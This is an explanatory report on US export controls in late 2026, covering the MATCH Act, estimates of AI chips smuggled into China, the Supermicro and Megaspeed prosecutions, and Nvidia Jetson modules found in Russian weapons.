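### What Congress was considering in late 2026

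The main proposal for lithography equipment was the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it with members of both parties in April 2026, and lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill in July, along with two bills on finished AI chips.

According to Tom's Hardware, the MATCH Act would write restrictions on immersion lithography machines and on five named firms into law, so that a later administration could not relax them by changing a regulation. The bill also tries to shorten the delay between American and allied rules. In the version described by ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match US controls on tools and servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and its Japanese counterparts,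 whose machines all contain some American technology. In a statement from Senate Democrats, the bill's sponsors argue that Beijing uses front companies to easily evade rules that name particular companies. The Sophgo case supports this argument.

The bill's servicing restrictions are its most powerful provision because they affect machines that China already owns. Early versions would have banned servicing. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the ban so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. A country that expects to lose servicing has a strong reason to train its own technicians and make its own spare parts, so the threat is likely to be most effective the first time.

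IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk. The Dutch government objects that it should decide what Dutch companies export, and the EU's trade commissioner wants allies to agree on such rules through consultation. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the defence package, which was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Five days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad as written and that it might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to try to stop the act.

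## How many data-centre AI chips have been smuggled into China?

In the most detailed public estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI calculated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Demand for smuggled chips is strong because Chinese factories make only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips.

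The middle figure is about a third of the AI computing power in China but only about 3% of the world's. It covers chips that physically entered the country and excludes those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice that US rules generally allowed at the time.

Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a lawful sales channel and then sold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow separately at each stage and combined the results.

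### Chips that left lawful channels

To count smuggled chips, Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that indictments and press investigations had described, leaving out failed attempts. Two of the twelve cases account for about 90% of the computing power. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out.

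| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 29,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 159,000 | 280,000 |

Many of the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The figures imply that one B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch AI then adjusted for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that Megaspeed diverted anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips. It also applied a general discount that keeps about 80% of the total in the middle case. Finally, it divided by the detection rate, with 25% as the middle guess. Taking the midpoint of each range gives:

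Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000

All cases: (106,000 + 56,000 + 28,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 608,000

The published median is somewhat lower, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI randomly sampled every input many times instead of using midpoints. The 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The midpoint result falls to about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and rises to about 780,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia says it has since located "substantially" all of the chips.

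### Chips on sale in China

China does not ban the sale of chips under US export controls, so dealers advertise them and journalists can count the dealers. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers and The New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI used such reports to estimate that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024. It widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists published counts. It assumed that a dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

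Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer. In the middle case, dealers handle 82% of the trade. So if 75 dealers sell 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges in proportional terms, the total for a year is:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

The average dealer probably sells more than 1,600, because one dealer with 12,000 sales adds about as much to the total as 59 dealers with 204 each. Nobody knows how many very large dealers there are, which is the main reason this method gives such a wide range.

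The largest known dealers appeared during a temporary tightening of US rules. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July, and that one dealer handled almost $400 million. Epoch AI therefore allowed for dealers selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year in that period. The sales method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

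The dealers' prices also indicate how much the controls cost Chinese buyers. One dealer sold 4,800 chips for about $230 million, 28% above the manufacturers' price of about $180 million. Another charged about $103 million for some 2,000 chips worth about $50 million. Russia pays Chinese sellers a far higher premium for goods on the common high-priority list, although China is free to sell most of them.

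### Combining the two results

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the estimate of chips that left lawful channels because court documents give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, although averaging the two medians with those weights would give less than 615,000.

Averaging the draws explains the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two methods gives 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million with equal probability. Each method has a median of 500,000. But if we draw one number from each and average them, the median of the nine possible results is 1.1 million, because a single high draw pulls the average up. Epoch AI notes this effect, which is modest in its own data.

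Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are mostly unrelated. The errors are partly related, because five of the twelve smuggling cases are also in the list of evidence on sales, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The publicly alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies that this lawful supply was a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips therefore make up about 20% of China's total supply at the bottom of the interval and nearly 60% at the top. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled computing power exceeds that of China's lawful H20 purchases, which cost almost $18 billion and supplied about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

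The smuggled share is smaller if China's total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. 660,000 would be just under a quarter of that total.

### Why two other estimates are lower

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, started from their figure to estimate the number for 2025.

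| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, or 103,000 H100-equivalents | 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100-equivalents | 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents |
| Both years | 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents | 466,000 chips, or 663,000 H100-equivalents |

About half of the gap comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips over the two years, and its figures imply that the average chip has 19% more computing power. For 2024, it assumed that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while the CNAS model assumed 67%. Epoch AI assumed that the rest were mostly A100s, an older chip with about a third of the computing power of an H100. For 2025, it assumed that about half were Blackwell chips, while Zakaria assumed more H100s. Epoch AI's 2025 assumption is better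 supported, because the Financial Times had found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the banned chip buyers wanted most, and prosecutors later described shipments of B200s.

The intervals overlap almost entirely. The CNAS interval for 2024 alone runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. But this agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would provide, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for dealers and their sales. Only the list of cases is largely new.

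Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of the capacity for running them. Both estimates are well below a third. In 2024, Chinese companies could still buy H20s lawfully, and Huawei was using dies from TSMC. On Epoch AI's figures, the amount of computing power smuggled roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the lawful supply of H20s stopped in April 2025.

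Grunewald and Fist also checked their estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in a year against 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is compatible with the estimate, although Grunewald and Fist considered the data unreliable.

### What documents alone can confirm

C4ADS looked for direct evidence of smuggled chips in Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

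At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips, so the two sets of records together document around 500, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's total.

The gap is weak evidence of whether the large estimates are right, because smugglers have good reason to keep controlled chips out of such records. C4ADS's findings are more useful for identifying customers, since most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. They bought the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars, from sellers without recognised credentials.

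### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro. Prosecutors charged Liaw, Supermicro employee Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and outside broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The company was not a defendant (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). In August Supermicro said that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

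Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. In the March indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion, but they also allege that the buyer had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered.

Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This comparison supports the prosecutors' account without depending on any witness.

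Sun pleaded guilty in October to four charges, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao financed server purchases and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

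Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, because reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought from other suppliers. In new charges, prosecutors say that Liaw had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At eight chips a server, that is more than 8,000 chips. Some of them may be counted in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed totals, but the overlap would be small compared with 130,000 chips. The allegation also makes it less likely that Megaspeed diverted nothing, which was the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

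### Megaspeed and the cases that came later

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. The missing 50,000 are the chips in Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed rented out many of its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, which was generally legal. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

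One of the company's executives was Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of having ties to Chinese intelligence. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Prosecutors have not charged her, but the new Supermicro indictment refers to an unnamed Megaspeed executive whose career matches hers.

The largest single smuggling claim also concerns her. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which Chinese companies used to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her. The price per chip is the same as in the Supermicro case, so with the same mix of chip models the shipments would amount to about 420,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the cases on Epoch AI's April list combined.

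If the report is accurate, Epoch AI's middle estimate is probably too low. But the report relies on two anonymous sources, which are weaker evidence than a guilty plea, and it is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips are also part of the Megaspeed case or arrived after 2025.

Another case became public on 1 October 2026, with the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send controlled servers to China. The announcement says the chips are common in AI applications, using the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" for AI. At the Supermicro price, $300 million would buy about 10,000 chips. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of this technology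 to the Chinese government. Lui has not yet stood trial.

Most of the other cases are smaller. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company and one of Nvidia's official partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI lists that case at about 10,000 chips. A US plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global sent abroad, and the authorities believe the chips reached China.

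The later cases fit Epoch AI's view that most smuggling had escaped notice by April 2026. They also suggest that the trade is concentrated, since a few companies that each ordered tens of thousands of chips account for most of the known volume, and universities and small dealers for very little. Grunewald notes that in most of the cases a little-known company ordered, and received, far more chips than it had any clear use for.

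### How the US rules changed during 2026

While prosecutors pursued these cases, BIS made some chips easier to buy lawfully. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800. The B200 scores about 40,000, so it still does not qualify.

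The decision could reduce smuggling if lawful chips replaced smuggled ones, but few have arrived. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, which together provide a twelfth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. The limit also rules out the Blackwell chips that buyers most want. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but do little to keep them dependent on American chips, because China was continuing to replace foreign technology.

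In May, BIS issued guidance that buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a licence even for chips going to data centres outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a licence to buy an H100, but an independent Malaysian company could still buy one and rent it to a Chinese customer.

The distinction depends on who controls a company. Megaspeed is registered in Singapore, but New York Times reporters who visited its office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most directors were based in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS concluded that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. A seller who checks only where a company is registered would miss these possible ties.

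On 16 November BIS issued a rule that is also aimed at rented chips, and it took effect without the usual period for public comment. The rule is meant to keep companies based in arms-embargoed countries, such as China, from using American chips to train advanced models. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the commerce secretary considers riskier than normal. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

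The five countries include the places at the centre of the Supermicro, Megaspeed and Aperia cases, but not Vietnam or India, two of the three countries on the routes that C4ADS traced. They also don't include Japan, where prosecutors say the front company for Megaspeed's servers was located. Trade can move to countries outside the five, just as it moved when Russia changed suppliers, although an order for 10,000 servers is much easier to notice in a new country than an order for bearings.

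Restricting chip rental could also increase smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A company that can no longer rent in Malaysia has a stronger reason to pay a smuggler, just as the H20 restriction of 2025 sent buyers to dealers. The extra smuggling might still supply less computing power than the rented data centres did, because smugglers, unlike rental companies, have to move the servers.

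### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Until late 2026, Nvidia disputed that significant smuggling was happening. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said he saw no evidence of diversion. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips".

Jensen Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had been smuggled. He said he believed the diversion happened after Nvidia sold its chips to server makers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that when a senator asked about the customers of companies that rent out chips, Huang replied that "they're not my customers". In his written statement to the committee, he said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no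 company could stop smuggling alone.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that this contradicted Huang's earlier assurances. Nvidia has a commercial interest in blaming companies further down the supply chain, since sellers are liable mainly for what they know or have reason to know. A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The known cases also mostly fit Huang's account, because the alleged smugglers bought servers from companies such as Supermicro.

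Megaspeed fits it less well, because Nvidia dealt with the company directly and made it an official partner. Jensen Huang testified that he first learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. Sales could therefore have continued for at least five months after he learned of the investigation.

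Despite Nvidia's refusal to supply it, Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban, according to trade records described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia designs all these chips, but once server makers and resellers hold them, a buyer Nvidia has rejected can still find someone willing to sell.

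## How do small AI computers end up in weapons, and could they be controlled?

Nvidia's Jetson modules are edge AI computers smaller than a playing card, and the entry-level kit costs $249. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, but investigators have since found Jetsons in several Russian weapons. Nvidia has lost track of servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so it has little chance of tracking Jetsons.

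In a weapon, a Jetson analyses camera and sensor data on the spot, as it does in the robots and factory machines that Inven Global's *Nvidia's Next Step* describes. Jamming often cuts the radio link that lets an operator see through a drone's camera, but onboard software can keep the drone on course without it. Some of this software only follows a target that the operator has already picked, while other software picks the target itself. Both kinds can run on the same module, so finding a Jetson in a drone doesn't show whether the operator or the software chose the target.

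### What investigators found

The first well-documented case is the Lancet, a small drone that circles over the front until its operator dives it into a target. In December 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that the Lancet-3 contained a Jetson TX2, a small AI computer that Nvidia launched in 2017. Russian videos from around that time showed a message that the drone had locked onto a target. This suggests that its software could follow a target, but an operator still found the target on a video screen. The computer is old enough that its Russian buyer may have acquired it lawfully before the invasion.

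The V2U, a small attack drone that Russia used around Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine, is a clearer case of a recent purchase. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined one and reported in June 2025 that its computer was a Leetop A203, a Chinese product built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The Orin line went on sale only after the invasion, so the module cannot have come from pre-war stock. The service also said that the drone could search for and select targets on its own, but the recovered parts support this only indirectly. The drone had a single satellite-navigation unit, which is consistent with navigating by comparing camera images with stored pictures, but that is a different task from choosing a target.

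In the same month, a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described a new version of the Geran-2, the long-range attack drone that Russia developed from Iran's Shahed. It carried a thermal camera, a Jetson Orin and a radio modem. Klochkov said it finds and strikes targets without outside commands. This is uncertain because the modem would let a distant operator watch the video and steer. His account is also weaker evidence than a published laboratory examination.

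Ukrainian specialists later found a Jetson among the 35 electronic components they identified in the S-71 Monokhrom, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*. The military intelligence service wrote only that the Jetson "may indicate" the use of AI. The missile also contained a camera from the jet-powered Geran-4 drone, parts of a radar-seeking sensor that Russia has begun to fit to Geran-2s, and parts of the homing head of the Kinzhal ballistic missile. The missile therefore has other ways to find a target, and the Jetson may do anything from recognising objects to processing the camera's images for navigation.

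Ukrainian investigators say that drones Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia from May to July 2026 chose their own targets, which is their strongest claim. A list of parts cannot prove this, nor can video of a hit alone, which would look the same whether or not an operator had marked the target beforehand. The best evidence would be the drone's software, or circumstances that rule out a human choice, such as a drone with no working radio link hitting a vehicle that had only just arrived.

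The identification of the modules is reliable because a Jetson is hard to fake. A counterfeiter would need a working processor that runs Nvidia's software. Ukraine's military intelligence service does have an interest in the conclusion, and ArmyInform quotes its argument that the Jetson in the new missile proves the need for tighter sanctions. That interest is a stronger reason for caution about claims of autonomy, which are hard for outsiders to check, than about the presence of a part that the service can photograph.

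### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has responded to such findings by saying that it cannot track its products after sale. This is largely true for single modules, because a module may go through several lawful sales, to distributors, shops and companies such as Leetop, before it reaches a drone maker.

Nvidia has more control over its data-centre chips than over its small Jetson computers. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign companies that rent out AI computing must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove their chips' identity and location to BIS auditors. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after delivery. These methods depend on large customers that stay in one place, keep their chips online and want to buy more. A drone's computer may never connect to the internet. Nvidia could still learn more about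 the firms that buy Jetsons by the thousand, since it or its distributors deal with them directly.

### Far below the speed limit

The Jetson needs no export licence for most destinations because it is slow by the standards of US chip controls. Because it is made for robots rather than data centres, it is exempt as long as its total processing performance (TPP) stays below 4,800.

For the $249 kit, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, Nvidia advertises 67 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Like the headline figures for the H100, this assumes sparse data, so it must be halved for the US measure:

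67 ÷ 2 = 33.5 trillion operations per second

33.5 × 8 = 268

The kit scores under 6% of the limit. The table gives the same calculation for other models. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 차세대 로봇용 AI 컴퓨터 공개…휴머노이드 시장 공략*, reports the speeds of the T2000 and T3000, which Nvidia plans to release in early 2027, but does not specify whether those speeds assume sparse data. The table therefore gives a range for those two, starting with the result if they do.

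| Module | Advertised speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 (2017) | 1.33, 16-bit | 21 | 0.4% |
| Orin Nano Super | 67, 8-bit, sparse | 268 | 6% |
| AGX Orin, largest version | 275, 8-bit, sparse | 1,100 | 23% |
| T2000 | 400, 4-bit | 800 to 1,600 | 17% to 33% |
| T3000 | 865, 4-bit | 1,730 to 3,460 | 36% to 72% |
| T5000 | 2,070, 4-bit, sparse | 4,140 | 86% |

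Sparsity matters most for the T5000, the fastest Jetson on sale. Nvidia's figure of 2,070 trillion operations per second assumes sparsity, so the module's TPP is about 14% below the limit. If the T5000 reached that speed without sparsity, its TPP would be 8,280 and it would need a licence for China. The T2000, T3000 and T5000 all belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as does the B200 that smugglers prize. A rule based on chip generation rather than speed would cover robot computers as well as data-centre chips.

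The fastest Jetson models may not stay exempt for long. The range's top speed almost quadrupled in about three years, and another increase of that size would take it far past the 4,800 TPP threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, already exceeds it. When BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia had to stop selling the card in China. It then released a Chinese version with a TPP of about 4,707, roughly 11% slower. Nvidia could do the same with a future Jetson, and few robots would perform much worse as a result.

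A limit on each chip also doesn't cap the total computing power a buyer can own. Eighteen of the $249 kits have a combined TPP above 4,800 and cost less than $4,500, and 60 of them match an H100's TPP for about half its price. But if someone tried to train a large model on these kits, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from each other. Each kit's network port moves about an eighth of a gigabyte a second, while an H100's links to other H100s move 900, roughly 7,000 times as much. A thousand drones that each run their own small model don't need such fast links.

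### The rules that do apply

Selling these computers to Russia is already illegal in almost every country that matters to Nvidia. US rules require a licence to send practically any computer there, even for a reseller in Hong Kong or Dubai, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses it. The common high-priority list includes processing units for computers, and since March 2024 EU exporters of listed goods have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

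The ban on military end use adds little for exports to Russia, which already require a licence because of the destination alone. It could matter more for sales to a drone maker in China or a front company in a third country. But for China the ban covers only listed goods, and a shop that sells ten modules to a company with a name like "Smart Agriculture Technology" has no obvious reason to suspect military use.

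The V2U illustrates the gap in US export controls. A Chinese company can lawfully buy Jetson modules, build them into small computers and sell those to other Chinese companies. The first step that breaks US rules is the sale to Russia, usually by a Chinese trading firm that is as easy to replace as the other intermediaries in Russia's trade.

A stricter rule for Russia would therefore change nothing. To make the modules harder for Russian weapons makers to get, the United States would have to restrict sales to the countries the modules pass through, above all China.

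### The proposal of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, the press reported that US officials were considering restrictions of roughly this kind. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), the proposal was to tighten export rules for the Jetson line. The Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin were among the candidates, but officials had not decided which models, if any, to include.

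The EconoTimes report on the Jetson proposal names no official, agency or document and does not explain how a rule would work. The proposal could have come up when Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days later, but the committee's notice did not list it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the questions as being about advanced chips smuggled into China and Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. According to Johnson, the rule that BIS issued on 16 November concerns data centres. Until BIS publishes a draft, the Jetson proposal is best treated as an idea under discussion.

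Even so, the purpose of the restriction is unclear. EconoTimes presents the Jetson as a computer for developing robots and the proposal as a widening of the dispute over China's access to AI chips. A rule meant to slow Chinese robot makers would differ from one meant to keep modules out of Russian drones. A robot maker needs thousands of fast modules every year, along with Nvidia's software updates and technical support, whereas a weapons factory can use old, slow modules without support and needs few of them compared with the civilian market.

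### What a control would catch

The simplest rule would be a lower speed limit, but it would also cover consumer electronics. BIS would have to set the limit at 268 or less to cover the $249 kit. Apple advertised 35 trillion operations a second for the AI processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro. If those are 8-bit operations, as is usual for such figures, the phone's TPP is 280, so the limit would cover it too. The limit would have to be 21 to cover the TX2 from the Lancet. It would have to be 2.4, one two-thousandth of the present limit, to cover every chip that can run a small vision model on thirty pictures a second, which takes about 300 billion operations a second.

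BIS could avoid restricting phones by controlling only modules that companies design or market for robots and drones. The current exemption already depends on how companies market a chip. But sellers could easily evade a rule based on marketing, since they could sell the same board as a computer for security cameras or shop tills.

Such a rule would mostly affect civilians. Nvidia said in 2025 that more than two million developers had used its robotics products. They include students, warehouse operators and makers of farm and factory equipment. In August 2026 Nvidia added the Jetson Orin Nano 2. *Nvidia unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 for edge AI robots and drones* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as an entry-level computer for robots, drones and vision systems. Each new model leads owners to resell older ones, and manufacturers don't see those sales. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a hard-to-track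 computer becomes uncontrollable after about two years, and entry-level Orins have already been on sale for longer than that.

### Substitutes and free models

If Jetsons became hard to get, buyers could turn to other chips. The table compares the $249 kit with four alternatives, using the speeds their makers advertise for 8-bit numbers. The last column shows how many times over each chip could, on paper, run the small vision model.

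| Chip | Company | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Multiple of the small model's needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super, without sparsity | Nvidia, United States | 33.5 | 268 | 112 |
| BM1684X | Sophgo, China | 32 | 256 | 107 |
| Hailo-8 | Hailo, Israel | 26 | 208 | 87 |
| Ascend 310 | Huawei, China | 16 | 128 | 53 |
| RK3588 | Rockchip, China | 6 | 48 | 20 |

Chips don't reach their advertised speed in practice, but even at a tenth of it, the slowest of these would have twice the speed needed to run the small model. So for this kind of task, a weapons maker who lost access to Jetsons would mainly lose convenience rather than capability.

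The substitutes look worse by comparison when the software has to do more than recognise objects. 박 reports that the T3000 can run language models and models that combine pictures with text, which a robot needs to follow spoken instructions. Such models need memory as well as speed. One with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, which is more than twice the T2000's 16 gigabytes but fits easily in the T5000's 128. None of the four other chips in the table can run a model of that size at a useful speed.

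Some of the substitutes also come from foundries that the United States can influence. Samsung makes the RK3588 for Rockchip, and TSMC made chips for Sophgo until the Huawei affair. A government determined to cut off every such chip could press the foundries. But China's factories can make chips of this class without the most advanced machines, because the chips are small and buyers who need only modest speed can accept an older process.

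Hardware rules don't cover the other half of the system, the trained model. The best-known family of small vision models is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which the American researcher Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced in 2015. Anyone can download versions already trained to recognise 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and trucks. Developers use a single desktop graphics card to adapt them to other tasks, from spotting crop disease to finding faults in circuit boards. Redmon stopped this research in 2020, saying that its military uses and its effects on privacy had become impossible to ignore, but the models stayed online and other developers kept improving them.

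Even if US law restricted these model files, withdrawing them now would achieve little, because copies exist all over the world. To turn a free model into a weapon, however, its users still need aerial pictures of military targets, tests in bad weather and against camouflage, and a way to connect the model to the drone's steering. Russia has been able to collect the pictures and test results in Ukraine, and export controls cannot take them away.

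### The case for a control

Supporters of a control can point out that Russian designers chose Jetsons for a small operator-flown drone, a long-range attack drone and a cruise missile, although other chips were available. Nvidia supplies mature software and detailed documentation, and many engineers already know how to use them, which presumably influenced the choice. EconoTimes reports that moving away from Jetson would involve revising software, adapting models and testing, and that Chinese alternatives may be slower. Both sides in the war change their drones every few months, so even a short delay could put Russia at a disadvantage.

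The main uncertainty is how long the delay would last. The table of substitutes suggests months rather than years for a small vision model, since the new chip is faster than the model needs and the remaining work is mostly programming. Russia would also have time to prepare, because BIS would probably have to announce a rule before enforcing it, and buyers could stock up in the meantime, as Chinese companies did with memory chips in December 2024. A weapons maker could store enough $249 computers for a long production run on a warehouse shelf.

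Supporters also have a stronger case for controlling the fastest modules than the entry-level ones. At launch, Nvidia charged $2,999 per T5000 for orders of 1,000 or more, 12 times the price of the entry-level kit. Fewer customers need a T5000, Nvidia or a large distributor usually knows who they are, and no chip in the table of substitutes comes close to its speed. Computer controls worked best under these conditions in the 1990s. Requiring a licence for bulk orders of the fastest modules would spare students and hobbyists but still cover companies that build them into their own products.

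Such a rule would most affect Chinese robot makers. The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots to protect US AI buildout* reports that Unitree, which has just under a fifth of the world market for humanoid robots, has arranged to use an Nvidia Blackwell chip as the brain of one of its robots. The Pentagon recently added Unitree to its list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. That listing does not by itself forbid exports to the company, so to stop the sale, officials would need to make a new rule or add Unitree to the BIS blacklist.

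A ban would delay Unitree and reduce its robots' performance somewhat. It would also give a large customer to Chinese chip designers, who have had trouble persuading robot makers to give up Nvidia's software. The thermal-camera controls had a similar effect, and American producers blamed them for lost sales abroad. But at the top of the range, the designers of robot chips are further behind Nvidia than foreign camera makers were behind their American rivals in 2009, so a control on the fastest Jetsons would probably cause a longer delay than one on the $249 kit. It would still do little about the module in a Lancet, which had already been on the market for six years when investigators reported it.

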